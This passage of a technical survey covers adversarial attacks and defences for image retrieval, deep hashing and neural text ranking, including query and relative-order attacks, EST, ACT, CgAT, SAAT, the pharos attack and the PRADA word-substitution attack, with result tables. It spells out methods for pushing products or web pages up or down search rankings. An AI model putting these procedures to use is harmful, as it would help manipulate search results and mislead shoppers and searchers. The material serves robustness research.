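| Query, lower | 0.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 |

The query attacks were harder because they also had to keep other results in place. Among the candidate attacks, lowering hardly weakened with more queries, including on the bird photographs, where the percentile went from 99.6 for one query to 98.7 for ten. Raising weakened far more on CARS196, a collection of car photographs. At 2/255, the item reached percentile 0.5 for one query but only 26.6 on average for ten.

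Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry and their choice of queries. An item can't be close to two queries that are far from each other. If the queries are 1.2 apart, the item must be at least 0.6 from one of them. Random queries are often far apart, so raising an item for all of them is hard. The queries for a lowering attack are all neighbours of the same item and tend to be similar, so moving the item away from one usually moves it away from the rest.

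A real seller of running shoes would want to rank higher in searches for running shoes, and those queries resemble each other too. Testing a raising attack on ten random queries may therefore make it look harder than it would be for this seller.

The strength of these attacks also depends on the exact budget and model. In the 2020 experiments, lowering an item for one query on Stanford Online Products moved it to percentile 99.7 at ε = 0.01. The 2021 experiments used a differently trained model, and the attack moved the item only to percentile 55.7 at a slightly smaller limit of 2/255, but to 99.3 at 8/255. An attacker can therefore push a product almost to the bottom of the ranking with both models, but at different budgets.

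### A limit on side effects

When an attacker alters a query, the whole list can change. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a search for a lamp that starts to return shelves and toasters, which would make the user suspicious. They therefore added a second term to the loss, which keeps the five best-ranked other items, $C_{SP}$, near the top. For a lowering attack with altered query $\tilde{q}$, the loss becomes

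$$L_{QA-}(\tilde{q}, C; X) + \xi\, L_{QA+}(\tilde{q}, C_{SP}; X).$$

They call this the semantics-preserving query attack. Because the user sees the list, the extra term acts as a budget on the output, in addition to the budget ε on the input. Like the similarity term in Liu and colleagues' general formula for text, this term sets no hard limit; the weight ξ sets how much disturbance to the list the attacker will accept to move the chosen item.

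Zhou and colleagues varied ξ on the handwritten digits. The table shows average percentiles for one chosen item and for the five others.

| ξ | Raised item (from 50) | Five others | Lowered item (from 0.5) | Five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

With no limit, the lowering attack moved the chosen item to percentile 94.1, but it also moved the five others to 89.4, ruining the whole list much as a non-targeted attack would. Even at ξ = 100, the setting Zhou and colleagues used for lowering attacks, the five others ended up at percentile 1.6. In the test set of 10,000 digits, that is about 160th place, where most users would no longer see them.

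Only ξ = 10,000 kept the five others around 10th place. At that setting, the lowered item fell from about 50th to about 190th place, which is enough to hide a product. The raised item reached only about 3,790th place, which is too low to increase sales. In this experiment, a strict limit on the output therefore rules out the raising attack, but the lowering attack could still be useful to an attacker.

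For the 2021 version, Zhou and colleagues made the weight grow exponentially as the other results moved out of place. On the car photographs at 8/255, a query attack lowered a top item to percentile 99.6 without the limit, but only to 3.8 with it. The limited attack did better at the smaller budget of 2/255, reaching 10.0. Zhou and colleagues explain that larger changes soon disturb the other results, and the optimiser then works mainly on moving those back. But every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget could do at least as well. The weaker result at 8/255 is therefore a failure of the optimiser and should not reassure a defender.

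### Changing the order of the top results

A related attack rearranges several chosen items among themselves. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who alters the query so that products A to E appear in the order A, E, D, C, B. The goal is a set of inequalities between the products' distances to the query, one for each pair, so five products give ten inequalities. The attacker usually also wants the products to stay in the top *N* results, where shoppers can see them.

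Some orders of items cannot be produced by any query. If the embeddings of three items lie evenly spaced on a straight line, any query closer to the third item than to the middle one is also closer to the middle one than to the first, so no query can produce the order first, third, middle. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the share of pairs in the right order instead of a success rate, using a score from −1 to 1. A pair counts as wrong if either item has dropped out of the visible list.

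Keeping the items visible made it harder to put them in the desired order. On Stanford Online Products, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, an attack with no penalty for losing rank put 97% of pairs in the desired order, but the five items ended up around 975th place on average. With a strong penalty, the items stayed around 6th place and 72% of pairs were in order.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two commercial services that show 50 results, limiting themselves to 100 searches per attempt. Since they chose the desired order at random, about half the pairs of items were already in the right order before any attack. On Bing Visual Search, the attack raised this to 73% for five items and 58% for ten, but for 25 items it stayed at 50%. On JD SnapShop, the photo search of a large Chinese retailer, it reached 59% for ten items. In one demonstration on JD, the attack used 200 searches to produce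 the full order A, E, D, C, B, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level. The original scores of D and E were 0.5726 and 0.5700, so moving E ahead of D required only a tiny shift.

The attack on JD worked only with a small perturbation budget. Zhou and colleagues tried random perturbations of different sizes, with 50 attempts for each. At 16/255, almost all the chosen products disappeared from the 50 visible results, and at 8/255 usually no more than one remained. At 2/255, nearly all of them stayed, but in a noticeably different order. Bing was less sensitive, and the experiments there used 8/255. The best budget therefore depended on how strongly each service reacted to changes in the image, rather than on whether a person would notice them.

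### Small budgets in the shopping scenarios

Zhou and colleagues cap the change to each picture so that people won't notice it, but they do not test who would be looking, which differs between the seller, the rival and the intermediary.

A seller who alters their own photo has little reason to keep the change small, because neither shoppers nor the site have an earlier version to compare it with. The seller can take a new photograph or, more easily, copy the photo of a product that already ranks well. Zhou and colleagues noticed near-identical pictures on JD and mention sellers reusing the same image as one explanation. The service gave two such pictures scores of 0.5700 and 0.5521, so a copy doesn't necessarily rank in the same place as the original.

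Copying also requires no knowledge of the ranking model, and few sellers have that knowledge. In the 2020 tests on handwritten digits, a perturbation raised an item from percentile 50 to 2.1 on the model it was made for, but only to 31.3 on a different network, ResNet-18. A subtle perturbation might still be useful if the site removes duplicate photos, but the seller would not need to stay within 2/255 of an original that nobody else has seen.

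The case for a small budget is stronger when the target is a rival's photo, because the rival has the original, looks at the listing from time to time, and would replace a picture that looked damaged. However, the attacker first needs a way to change the photo, such as breaking into the rival's account. Anyone with that access could raise the price or mark the product as sold out, which is much simpler. The rival would probably notice this sooner than a faint change to the photo, so the adversarial attack makes sense mainly for someone who wants the damage to last. An attacker without access could add their own listings that rank above the rival's, each pushing it down one place.

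An intermediary who alters the query photo has to deceive the shopper who took it. If the results page doesn't display the uploaded picture, the shopper may never see the altered copy, and the change can be much larger than 8/255 without anyone noticing. But the shopper sees the results and knows what they photographed, so the limit on side effects fits this scenario better than the cap on pixel values.

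An intermediary who can also alter the reply can more easily reorder the results directly or insert an advertisement. Altering the query is therefore useful only to someone who handles the photo on its way to the search engine but can't change the list that comes back, such as the maker of a photo-editing app.

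## Adversarial training for image retrieval (2020–2026)

Yuan and colleagues define adversarial training for image search as the counterpart of their definition of an attack. The trainer takes images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, makes an altered version $x_i'$ of each image, and gives it the same label. The model then trains on both sets,

$$\{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \{(x_i', y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

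so that a search retrieves items relevant to $y_i$ whether the query is $x_i$ or $x_i'$.

The definition doesn't set a perturbation budget or an attack, so a model can meet it at 2/255 and fail it at 8/255. It also doesn't specify how the model should learn from the labels, which proved difficult.

### Why the classifier's recipe fails

In the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, the attack lowers the probability of the true label and training raises it again. Yuan and colleagues point out that hashing models have no such probabilities. The label "dog" determines which images should have similar codes but not what those codes should be, so training has no fixed target for the code of an altered image.

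Adversarial training for image retrieval can create altered images by attacking the triplet loss that the ranking model already uses. This loss is positive unless the relevant item is closer to the query than the irrelevant one by at least a set margin. But when Zhou and colleagues directly adapted the adversarial training method used for classifiers, the altered images were too hard to learn from and the model collapsed.

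Adversarial training can lower the loss by collapsing all embeddings to a single point. Suppose the margin is 0.2, and the attacker can put the relevant item at distance 1.0 from the query and the irrelevant one at 0.4. The loss is then 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the network gave every image the same embedding, all distances would be 0 and the loss would be 0.2, whatever the attacker did. No perturbation could change such a model's rankings, but the model couldn't distinguish relevant images from irrelevant ones.

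### Embedding-shifted triplets

The first defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed, in 2020, avoids the triplet loss when it creates the altered images. Every attack on a ranking has to move an embedding some distance, so a model whose embeddings hardly move should resist all of them. The embedding-shifted triplet (EST) defence alters each image on its own, to move its embedding as far as possible from where it started:

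$$\tilde{x} = x + \arg\max_{\|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} d(x + r, x)$$

The model then trains with the ordinary triplet loss on altered versions of the query, the relevant item and the irrelevant item. Training uses no clean images.

Training no longer collapses, but it is slow and the resulting model ranks clean images badly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to misleading gradients, which arise because nothing controls the direction of the shift. For example, suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with the query at 0, the relevant item at 0.1 and the irrelevant one at 1.0. If the attack moves the query to 1.5, the triplet loss pushes the irrelevant item away from 1.5 and so towards 0, where the query and the relevant item belong.

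The shift can also waste useful examples. With the query at 0, a relevant item at 0.6 and an irrelevant one at 0.5, the loss is 0.3. If the attack happens to move the irrelevant item to 1.0, the loss drops to zero and the model learns nothing from the triplet.

Leaving the query unaltered gives the other two images a stable reference point. This revised version of EST did better on all five collections Zhou and colleagues tested.

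### Anti-collapse triplets

The second defence, from 2021, chooses the direction of the shift. The anti-collapse triplet (ACT) attack moves the relevant item $c_p$ and the irrelevant item $c_n$ towards each other:

$$(r_p, r_n) = \arg\min_{r_p, r_n} \; \| f(c_p + r_p) - f(c_n + r_n) \|$$

Both perturbations must stay within ε. The model then computes the triplet loss from the clean query and the two altered items, and learns to separate the two items again.

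This limits how hard an example can become. If the attack succeeds completely, the two items have the same embedding and are equally far from the query, so the loss equals the margin, 0.2. A fully collapsed model also has a loss of 0.2. Collapse therefore doesn't reduce the loss even when the attack succeeds completely, and the model can get below 0.2 by keeping the items apart.

The table shows results on CUB-200-2011, the dataset of bird photographs. The attacks use the same perturbation limit as training, 8/255. Before an attack, the item to be raised ranks at about the 50th percentile and the item to be lowered at about the 2nd.

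| Defence | Recall@1, clean | mAP, clean | Raised item | Lowered item | Top result still in top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0% |
| EST | 8.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 97.9 | 0.0% |
| Revised EST | 13.6 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 40.2 | 0.1% |
| ACT | 27.5 | 12.2 | 15.5 | 37.7 | 1.0% |

EST removes most of the model's accuracy and provides almost no protection. Keeping only the query clean lowers the damage from percentile 97.9 to 40.2. ACT improves on this slightly and doubles clean recall, but only to about half that of the undefended model.

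Whether ACT protects anyone depends on the criterion. A drop to percentile 37.7 instead of 100 is a large improvement by Zhou and colleagues' measure, but it still means about 3,770th place in a collection of 10,000 items. The last column is closer to what a seller would care about. It shows how often a query attack pushes the first result out of the top four, which against ACT is 99% of the time.

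The results are better on Stanford Online Products, where ACT reduces recall from 62.9 to 47.5 and limits the demoted item's fall to percentile 10.5. The first result stays in the top four in 15.3% of cases, the highest share of the five collections.

The balance between accuracy and robustness also depends on which triplets the model trains on. With semi-hard sampling of triplets from the bird photographs, ACT had a clean recall of 20.3, and the attack lowered the item only to percentile 27.4. With soft-hard sampling, recall was 39.4, but the attack lowered the item to percentile 61.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that soft-hard sampling picks relevant and irrelevant items that start farther apart, so the attack rarely brings them together and the model gets less training in separating them.

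Training with the faster one-step FGSM attack had a similar effect. ACT's recall rose from 27.5 to 31.4, but the lowered item fell to percentile 70.2. EST trained with FGSM kept a recall of 47.7 but offered no protection, with the lowered item at percentile 100.

### The Empirical Robustness Score

Since a defender can't know which attack to expect, Zhou and colleagues combine the results of several attacks into an Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), the average of ten scores that are each scaled from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The table shows the calculation for the bird photographs.

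| Attack | Conversion to points | Undefended | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an item by altering it | 2 × percentile | 0 | 31.0 |
| Lower an item by altering it | 100 − percentile | 0 | 62.3 |
| Raise an item by altering the query | 2 × percentile | 0 | 30.2 |
| Lower an item by altering the query | 100 − percentile | 0.1 | 67.8 |
| Imitate a random image's embedding | 100 × (1 − cosine similarity) | 11.7 | 52.8 |
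| Move the query's embedding as far as possible | 100 × (1 − distance/2) | 11.9 | 58.95 |
| The same attack | Recall@1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Bring wrong-class items closer than right-class ones | Recall@1 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Move the query towards the nearest wrong-class item | Recall@1 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Push the first result out of the top four | Share that stays | 0 | 1.0 |
| **ERS (average)** | | **3.8** | **33.9** |

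All ten scores come from white-box attacks with simple goals. For example, the top-four test is a simplified form of the *QAIR* criterion, which requires every original result to disappear. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model that resists these simpler attacks will also resist harder versions, such as black-box attacks or attacks on several queries at once.

A real attacker would choose the attack that works, so a defence's worst score is more relevant than an average that treats all these attacks as equally likely. ACT's worst score in the table is 1.0. Against the attack that moves the query towards the nearest wrong-class item, recall is 14.9 with the defence and 14.1 without it.

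The score can also reward a partly collapsed model, so an ERS has to be read together with accuracy on clean images. In one experiment on the bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues trained EST on triplets chosen by distance-weighted sampling. An attacker could move an embedding by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the model scored over 99 points on that attack. But the imitation attack reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 with randomly chosen images, so the embeddings were probably almost identical to begin with. The model had an ERS of 20.6 and a clean recall of 6.3, while ACT with the same triplets had an ERS of 12.6 and a clean recall of 18.5.

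### Deriving the centre code

ATRDH, the first adversarial training method for hashing models, appeared in 2021 together with the targeted attack THA. It gives each training image a random target label and alters the image towards that label. It then penalizes the errors this causes in the similarities between altered and clean images. Wang, Lin and Li (2022) object in *CgAT* that a random target doesn't necessarily produce the most damaging image, so the model trains on weaker examples than it could.

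Their own method, centre-guided adversarial training (CgAT), supplies the fixed point that hashing lacks. For each image, it computes a "center code" $b^*$ that is close to the codes of relevant images $b_i^{(p)}$ and far from those of irrelevant ones $b_j^{(n)}$. With weights *w*, the code should minimise

$$\psi(b) = \sum_i w_i D_H(b, b_i^{(p)}) - \sum_j w_j D_H(b, b_j^{(n)}).$$

Trying every possible code would be hopeless, since 32 bits allow over four billion. Hamming distance depends only on the product of the two codes, which makes this unnecessary. Substituting its formula and collecting everything that does not depend on *b* into a constant ξ gives

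$$\psi(b) = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k v_k + \xi, \qquad v_k = \sum_i w_i b_{ik}^{(p)} - \sum_j w_j b_{jk}^{(n)}.$$

Each bit $b_k$ now appears in its own term. Because $b_k$ is either +1 or −1, the product $b_k v_k$ reaches its maximum, $|v_k|$, when $b_k$ has the same sign as $v_k$. The best code therefore sets each $b_k$ to the sign of $v_k$, which is the formula for the mainstay code of Yuan and colleagues.

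Suppose three relevant images have the values +, + and − at some position, and two irrelevant images both have +. With equal weights within each group, the relevant average is 1/3 and the irrelevant average is 1, so $v_k$ = 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. The centre code therefore has − at this position, even though most relevant images have +. A majority vote among the relevant images, as in the targeted attack DHTA, would choose +.

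Wang, Bai and colleagues also use this formula to attack models, under the name "pharos code". They sum $w_i b_i^{(p)} - w_j b_j^{(n)}$ over every pair of a relevant and an irrelevant image. Dividing that sum by the number of pairs gives a difference between two averages and leaves the signs unchanged. The three codes can still differ slightly, because the papers don't all measure the similarity of two label sets the same way.

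### Training with the centre code

CgAT keeps the hashing model's ordinary loss on clean images, $L_{ori}$, and adds a term for the altered ones:

$$L = L_{ori}(x) - \lambda \sum_{i} \frac{1}{K} (b_i^*)^{\top} f_\theta(x_i')$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network's output before the signs are taken, with values between −1 and +1. If a 32-bit output matches the centre code fully at 24 positions and opposes it fully at 8, the product divided by *K* is (24 − 8)/32 = 0.5. The image then adds −0.5 to the loss, whereas a perfect match would add −1.

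Training starts from a finished hashing model and the stored codes of all training images. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Compute each image's centre code from the stored codes.
3. Alter each image with seven steps of PGD, which move its output away from the centre code. Each step changes a pixel value by up to 2/255, and the total change may not exceed 8/255.
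4. Compute the combined loss from the clean and altered images, and update the network's parameters to lower it.
5. Recompute the codes of the clean images in the batch and store them for later centre codes.

Wang, Lin and Li go through the training set 30 times. Step 5 keeps the centre codes up to date as the network changes. Attacks such as THA and ProS-GAN learn their target codes with a separate network, and retraining that network after every batch would take far too long.

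The attack in step 3 moves the image away from the centre code, and the training in step 4 brings it back towards the same code. Wang, Lin and Li therefore describe CgAT as a min-max method. But $L_{ori}$ depends only on the clean image, so the attack can't affect it, and the combined loss looks more like the weighted sum used by Goodfellow and colleagues than the pure worst-case objective used by Mądry and colleagues.

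SAAT, the training method of Yuan and colleagues, uses the same two terms and a third, the quantisation loss:

$$L_{qua} = \left\| \tanh(f_\theta(x')) - \mathrm{sign}(f_\theta(x')) \right\|_2^2$$

This term penalises outputs that are far from +1 or −1. A smoothed output of 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one of 0.1 adds 0.81. The term makes the smoothed output approximate the real code more closely, but its weight is 0.0001, compared with 1 for the term that brings altered images back to the mainstay code.

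The defences differ in how much clean data they use. EST replaces every clean image with an adversarial one, and ACT replaces two of the three images in a triplet. ATRDH, CgAT and SAAT keep the whole clean loss and add an adversarial loss, so only these three fully match Yuan and colleagues' definition, which requires both clean and adversarial images.

### The price of robustness in hashing

Two papers, one by Wang, Lin and Li and the other by Yuan and colleagues, tested their defences on NUS-WIDE with the hashing method DPSH and a VGG11 network. The table gives mAP for unaltered queries and under three attacks. HAG moves a query away from its own code, and SDHA moves it away from the codes of relevant images. The third attack, in the last column, comes from the same paper as the defence. The *CgAT* scores are for 32-bit codes.

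| Paper | Defence | Unaltered | HAG | SDHA | Paper's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CgAT* | None | 82.20 | 17.18 | 17.82 | 9.93 |
| *CgAT* | ATRDH | 70.38 | 47.17 | 46.14 | 30.83 |
| *CgAT* | CgAT | 72.05 | 64.62 | 64.22 | 54.36 |
| SAAT | None | 82.00 | 13.28 | 11.06 | 9.70 |
| SAAT | ATRDH | 70.52 | 45.13 | 39.86 | 33.85 |
| SAAT | SAAT | 76.70 | 45.45 | 47.63 | 44.39 |

CgAT lowers clean mAP by about 10 points, a much smaller loss than the triplet defences caused on the bird photographs. It raises mAP under the strongest attack from 9.93 to 54.36. That attack uses the same centre code as the training but takes 100 small steps instead of seven. Under the weaker HAG and SDHA attacks, mAP is about 64, which makes the model look more robust.

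Neither the SAAT paper nor the CgAT paper tests the other's defence, but their scores for ATRDH are fairly close, so a rough comparison is possible. SAAT keeps almost 5 points more clean mAP, and CgAT keeps 10 points more under attack. Their loss functions are nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from details of the training.

The weight λ sets this balance. Wang, Lin and Li found that raising λ improved mAP under attack and lowered clean mAP, but at λ = 2 both scores fell.

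CgAT gained less on the other two collections. Under the same 100-step attack, it raised mAP from 17.04 to 37.89 on FLICKR-25K and from 8.87 to 34.15 on MS-COCO. Attacked queries still return much worse results than clean ones on all three collections.

### Weak attacks flatter a defence

The mAP measured under an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case mAP, because a better attack might lower it further. Wang, Bai and colleagues designed their pharos attack to bring the measured value closer to the worst case. The attack moves a query away from its pharos code and concentrates on the bits that still need to change. A bit whose output fully agrees with the pharos code gets a weight of 2.6, and one whose output is at zero gets 1.6. The attack ignores a bit once its output has passed −0.8, where the negative sign means it is opposite the pharos code.

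The difference this makes can be large. The table shows mAP on NUS-WIDE for DCH, another hashing method, with 32-bit codes.

| Attack | No defence | ATRDH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.43 | 70.50 |
| HAG | 25.28 | 29.47 |
| SDHA | 22.35 | 46.28 |
| Pharos attack | 15.04 | 21.65 |

ATRDH more than doubles the model's mAP under the SDHA attack. Under the pharos attack, the defence raises mAP by less than 7 points, about as much as it lowers mAP on clean images. When the hashing method was CSQ, mAP under the HAG attack was slightly lower with ATRDH than without it (18.34 against 19.91).

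HAG and SDHA normally run for far more steps than the pharos attack, so extra computation doesn't explain the pharos attack's strength. When Wang, Bai and colleagues ran each attack for 20 steps on an ATRDH-trained model for FLICKR-25K, mAP fell to 52.42 under HAG, 43.72 under SDHA and 37.58 under the pharos attack. The pharos attack levelled off after about 20 steps on undefended models but only after about 50 against ATRDH, so a short test would overstate how well the defence works.

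*CgAT* reports its largest gain over ATRDH, 18.61 points on FLICKR-25K, under SDHA, averaged over three code lengths. The size of this gain depends heavily on the use of a weak attack. With 64-bit codes, the gain under SDHA was 30.77 points because the attack lowered CgAT's mAP only to 69.91. HAG lowered the same model's mAP to 50.85, and the gain over ATRDH was only 6.87 points.

Even the pharos attack does not find the worst case. It appears to have been tested on the same DPSH model with ATRDH that Wang, Lin and Li used in *CgAT*, since the two papers report identical clean mAP and identical results for five older attacks. The pharos attack lowered this model's mAP to 37.37, while the simpler attack in *CgAT*, with the same number and size of steps, lowered it to 30.83. The two papers also report different scores for SDHA on this model, 42.78 and 46.14. A gap of a few points between two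 defences may therefore reflect how the attack was run.

Training on stronger adversarial examples does not consistently improve robustness either. Wang, Bai and colleagues trained models on images from the pharos attack, using the same combined loss as CgAT with λ = 1. On NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes, the pharos attack still lowered mAP from 68.50 on clean images to 37.70, below the 42.22 that ATRDH kept in their main experiments. With 64-bit codes, the new training did better than ATRDH, with an mAP of 49.70 compared with 39.54.

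### Does the attacker's label still come back?

Wang, Lin and Li measure every attack by ordinary mAP, including targeted ones such as DHTA. On FLICKR-25K with 32-bit codes, CgAT raises mAP under DHTA from 32.78 to 53.68. The model then retrieves more of the right images, but mAP doesn't measure how many results also have the label the attacker chose.

Yuan and colleagues do measure this. The table shows t-mAP for 32-bit codes under their own targeted attack. t-mAP counts the attacker's label as correct. The last row gives ordinary mAP for the SAAT-trained models on unaltered queries.

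| | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.90 | 73.99 | 58.00 |
| ATRDH | 79.00 | 55.31 | 44.11 |
| SAAT | 76.51 | 39.40 | 36.28 |
| Ordinary mAP with SAAT | 72.89 | 61.92 | 50.68 |

SAAT nearly halves t-mAP on NUS-WIDE but lowers it by only 12 points on FLICKR-25K. There, the defended model still retrieves the attacker's intended results for adversarial queries more accurately (t-mAP of 76.51) than it retrieves relevant results for ordinary queries (mAP of 72.89).

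Some of that t-mAP would exist without an attack, and the targeted attack ProS-GAN gives a rough idea of how much. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that it had practically no effect on an ATRDH-trained FLICKR-25K model. The model's mAP was 73.33 with the attack and 73.34 without, so the altered images behave almost like clean ones. Yuan and colleagues measured a t-mAP of 49.46 for ProS-GAN after the same kind of training. From a baseline of 49, their own attack gains about 40 points on the undefended model and about 27 on the one trained with SAAT. A defender who looked only at mAP would miss most of this.

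### Outside the training budget

The tests of these defences never exceed the budget used in training. Zhou and colleagues trained on photographs at 8/255 and tested at 2/255 and 8/255. For the small clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, they tested a range of budgets up to the training value of 77/255. CgAT, SAAT and the pharos study use 8/255 throughout. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just above its training budget, and a hashing model could well do the same.

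The hashing defences are also tested only against altered queries. Zhou and colleagues alter items in the collection as well, which is the relevant test for a seller who edits a product photograph. But such a seller need not keep the changes within 8/255, so a good result at that limit is weak evidence of how the model would rank the edited photograph.

Later work applies the same kind of training to CLIP, a widely used model that embeds images and captions in a common space. A robustly trained version resisted the attack in the examples from the 2025 study of source tracing. But that attack, like HAG, only pushes an image away from its original embedding. On hashing models, attacks that also use the codes of other images have repeatedly done more damage than HAG.

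## Editing text documents (2022–2026)

An attacker can change a pixel by one brightness level in 255 without anyone noticing, but can't change a word that slightly. Replacing "today" with "currently", for example, leaves a difference that anyone comparing the two versions will see. Researchers who attack text therefore use "imperceptible" in a weaker sense. They call an edit imperceptible if the document still reads fluently and keeps its meaning, so that a reader who sees only the edited version has no reason to suspect anything.

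Words also make the optimisation harder. PGD takes small steps, and a small step from the embedding of "today" leads to a point that corresponds to no word. An attacker can still compute which direction would raise the document's score, but must then look for a real word roughly in that direction.

### A floor on similarity

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, describe an attacker who wants a web page to rank higher for a chosen query and replaces some of its words with synonyms. The attacker can see the order of the search results but not the scores behind it. For a query *q* and a document *d*, the edited document $d^{adv}$ has to satisfy

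$$\mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d^{adv}) < \mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(d, d^{adv}) \geq \epsilon,$$

where *L* is the ranked list. Sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts, which come from a general-purpose model called the Universal Sentence Encoder.

In PRADA, ε is the minimum similarity an edited document must keep to the original, so a larger ε restricts the attacker more. This is the reverse of image attacks, where ε is the most each pixel may change. PRADA's condition can be rewritten as a cap on dissimilarity, 1 − Sim ≤ 1 − ε, but this still doesn't limit the number of words that change. An attacker could rewrite an entire page and still meet the condition, provided the encoder gives both versions similar embeddings.

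### How PRADA chooses its words

The attack has five steps:

1. Send many queries to the target system and collect the ranked lists. Train a surrogate model on them, treating the first document in each list as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant.
2. Compute a loss on the surrogate that penalises every rival the document fails to beat by a margin, much as Zhou and colleagues did for images. The words whose embeddings have the largest gradients are the "important" ones. Keep the top 50 for long documents or the top 20 for short passages.
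3. Move the embeddings of these words in the direction that lowers the loss, using three steps of PGD.
4. For each important word, list its synonyms and pick the one closest to the moved embedding. The synonyms come from a set of word vectors that keeps synonyms close together, and must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word.
5. Put the synonym into the document and check its rank on the real system. Keep the change if the rank has improved, and otherwise restore the old word. Then go on to the next important word.

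Wu and colleagues left out PGD's usual projection back into a budget because it made the attack weaker, so only the synonym list restricts the choice of words. Their published algorithm checks the document's rank after each replacement but never compares its overall similarity to the original with ε. They report that similarity afterwards as a result.

The rank check also matters more than the gradients. On long documents, the full attack raised 96.7% of its targets. It still raised 94.7% with random changes to the embeddings in step 3, and 86.1% with randomly chosen words in step 2. When Wu and colleagues dropped both the synonym list and the rank check and used the word nearest to each moved embedding, success fell to 39.6%. The attacker has up to 50 tries per document, tests each one on the target, and succeeds if any of them raises the document by at least one place.

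### The word-substitution set

A stricter way to limit the attacker is to list every document that the attacker may produce. Let *d* have *M* words $w_1, \ldots, w_M$, and let $S(w)$ be the permitted synonyms of the word *w*. The word-substitution set contains the documents in which synonyms replace at most a fraction ε of the words:

$$B_\epsilon(d) = \left\{ d' : w'_i \in \{w_i\} \cup S(w_i) \text{ for every } i, \;\; \#\{i : w'_i \neq w_i\} \leq \epsilon M \right\}$$

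This ε is a cap, as it is for images. The definition resembles an ℓ0 limit, which limits how many values can change, but it also requires that each changed word be replaced by one of its synonyms.

For a document of 100 words and ε = 0.05, the attacker may replace up to five words. If every word has ten synonyms, the set of allowed documents contains about 7.6 trillion documents. That is too many to test one by one, but the set is exactly defined, so it is possible to prove guarantees about every document in it. The definition does not allow the attacker to insert, delete or reorder words, although someone who edits their own web page can do all three.

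PRADA's own cap is a number of words rather than a fraction, so its strictness depends on the length of the text. The long documents in its tests average 1,129 words, so the cap of 50 words allows changes to about 4% of the text. The short passages average 58 words, so the cap of 20 words allows changes to about a third. The attack changed only 7.8% of the words in the passages, but the typical edited passage would still fall outside a word-substitution set with ε = 0.05.

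### What each budget misses

Suppose a 200-word leaflet tells patients to take a medicine with food, and an attacker changes "with" to "without". This alters 0.5% of the words and reverses the advice. A cap on the share of changed words doesn't prevent this, because it treats all words alike. Restricting substitutions to listed synonyms does, but only if the list is reliable. In an example from Wu and colleagues, PRADA raised a page about Japan's government from rank 60 to rank 35. The edits turned "constitutional monarchy" into "constitution monarchy" and "it awards the vote" into "he awards the vote".

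Embedding similarity can also fail on the leaflet, because it compresses each version into one vector, which a single changed preposition or an added "not" may barely move. The 2026 version of *EMPRA*, an attack that inserts a sentence into a document, acknowledges that similarity scores can stay high when a text contradicts the original, so it adds a check in which a language model judges whether the edited document still supports what the original said. This check would catch the leaflet, but it doesn't test whether the original supports everything in the edited document. An attacker could therefore keep every original statement, add an advertisement or a false claim, and still pass.

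Human ratings of PRADA's documents suggest that a high similarity score can miss changes that readers notice. The edited long documents were on average 95.2% similar to the originals. Three judges gave the same kind of edit an average rating of 1.37, on a scale where 2 means completely consistent with the original and 1 means that a reader can still understand the original information.

Fluency is usually measured as perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the successive words of a text. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. In *EMPRA*'s tests on short passages, PRADA's synonyms made the text much less natural, raising the average perplexity from 37.3 to 94.4, while EMPRA's inserted sentences lowered it to 34.4. But perplexity doesn't measure how far a text departs from the original or whether it is true.

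Human judgement comes closest to what "imperceptible" is supposed to mean, but the results depend on the test. Judges recruited by Wu and colleagues accepted 85% of PRADA's documents as unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, found only 62% for PRADA and 85% for the originals. They used different documents, attacked a different type of model, and had five judges rate 32 examples per attack. In both studies, judges decided whether each document looked manipulated. They could do this without knowing what the original said, so they could miss a change in meaning that read naturally.

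### A low bar for success

Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the edited document ranks any higher than the original. They tested attacks on 200 queries from each of two collections based on Bing search results. For each query, they attacked nine documents spread over ranks 11 to 100. The table compares PRADA with three simpler attacks that have the same limit on how many words they can replace. All figures are percentages.

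| Attack | Documents: success | Words changed | Similarity | Passages: success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7 | 4.0 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 7.8 | 93.2 |
| Query terms repeated in the text | 93.1 | 12.8 | 87.9 | 99.5 | 24.0 | 85.6 |
| First words replaced at random | 65.9 | 13.0 | 90.9 | 9.3 | 24.5 | 78.1 |
| Last words replaced at random | 10.7 | 13.0 | 91.1 | 20.7 | 24.5 | 78.7 |

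PRADA's main advantage over repeating the query, an old form of web spam, is that it changes the document less. On passages, repeating the query succeeds more often than PRADA but is much easier to detect. At the strictest setting tested, a spam detector flagged 99.4% of the documents with repeated query terms and 19.2% of PRADA's.

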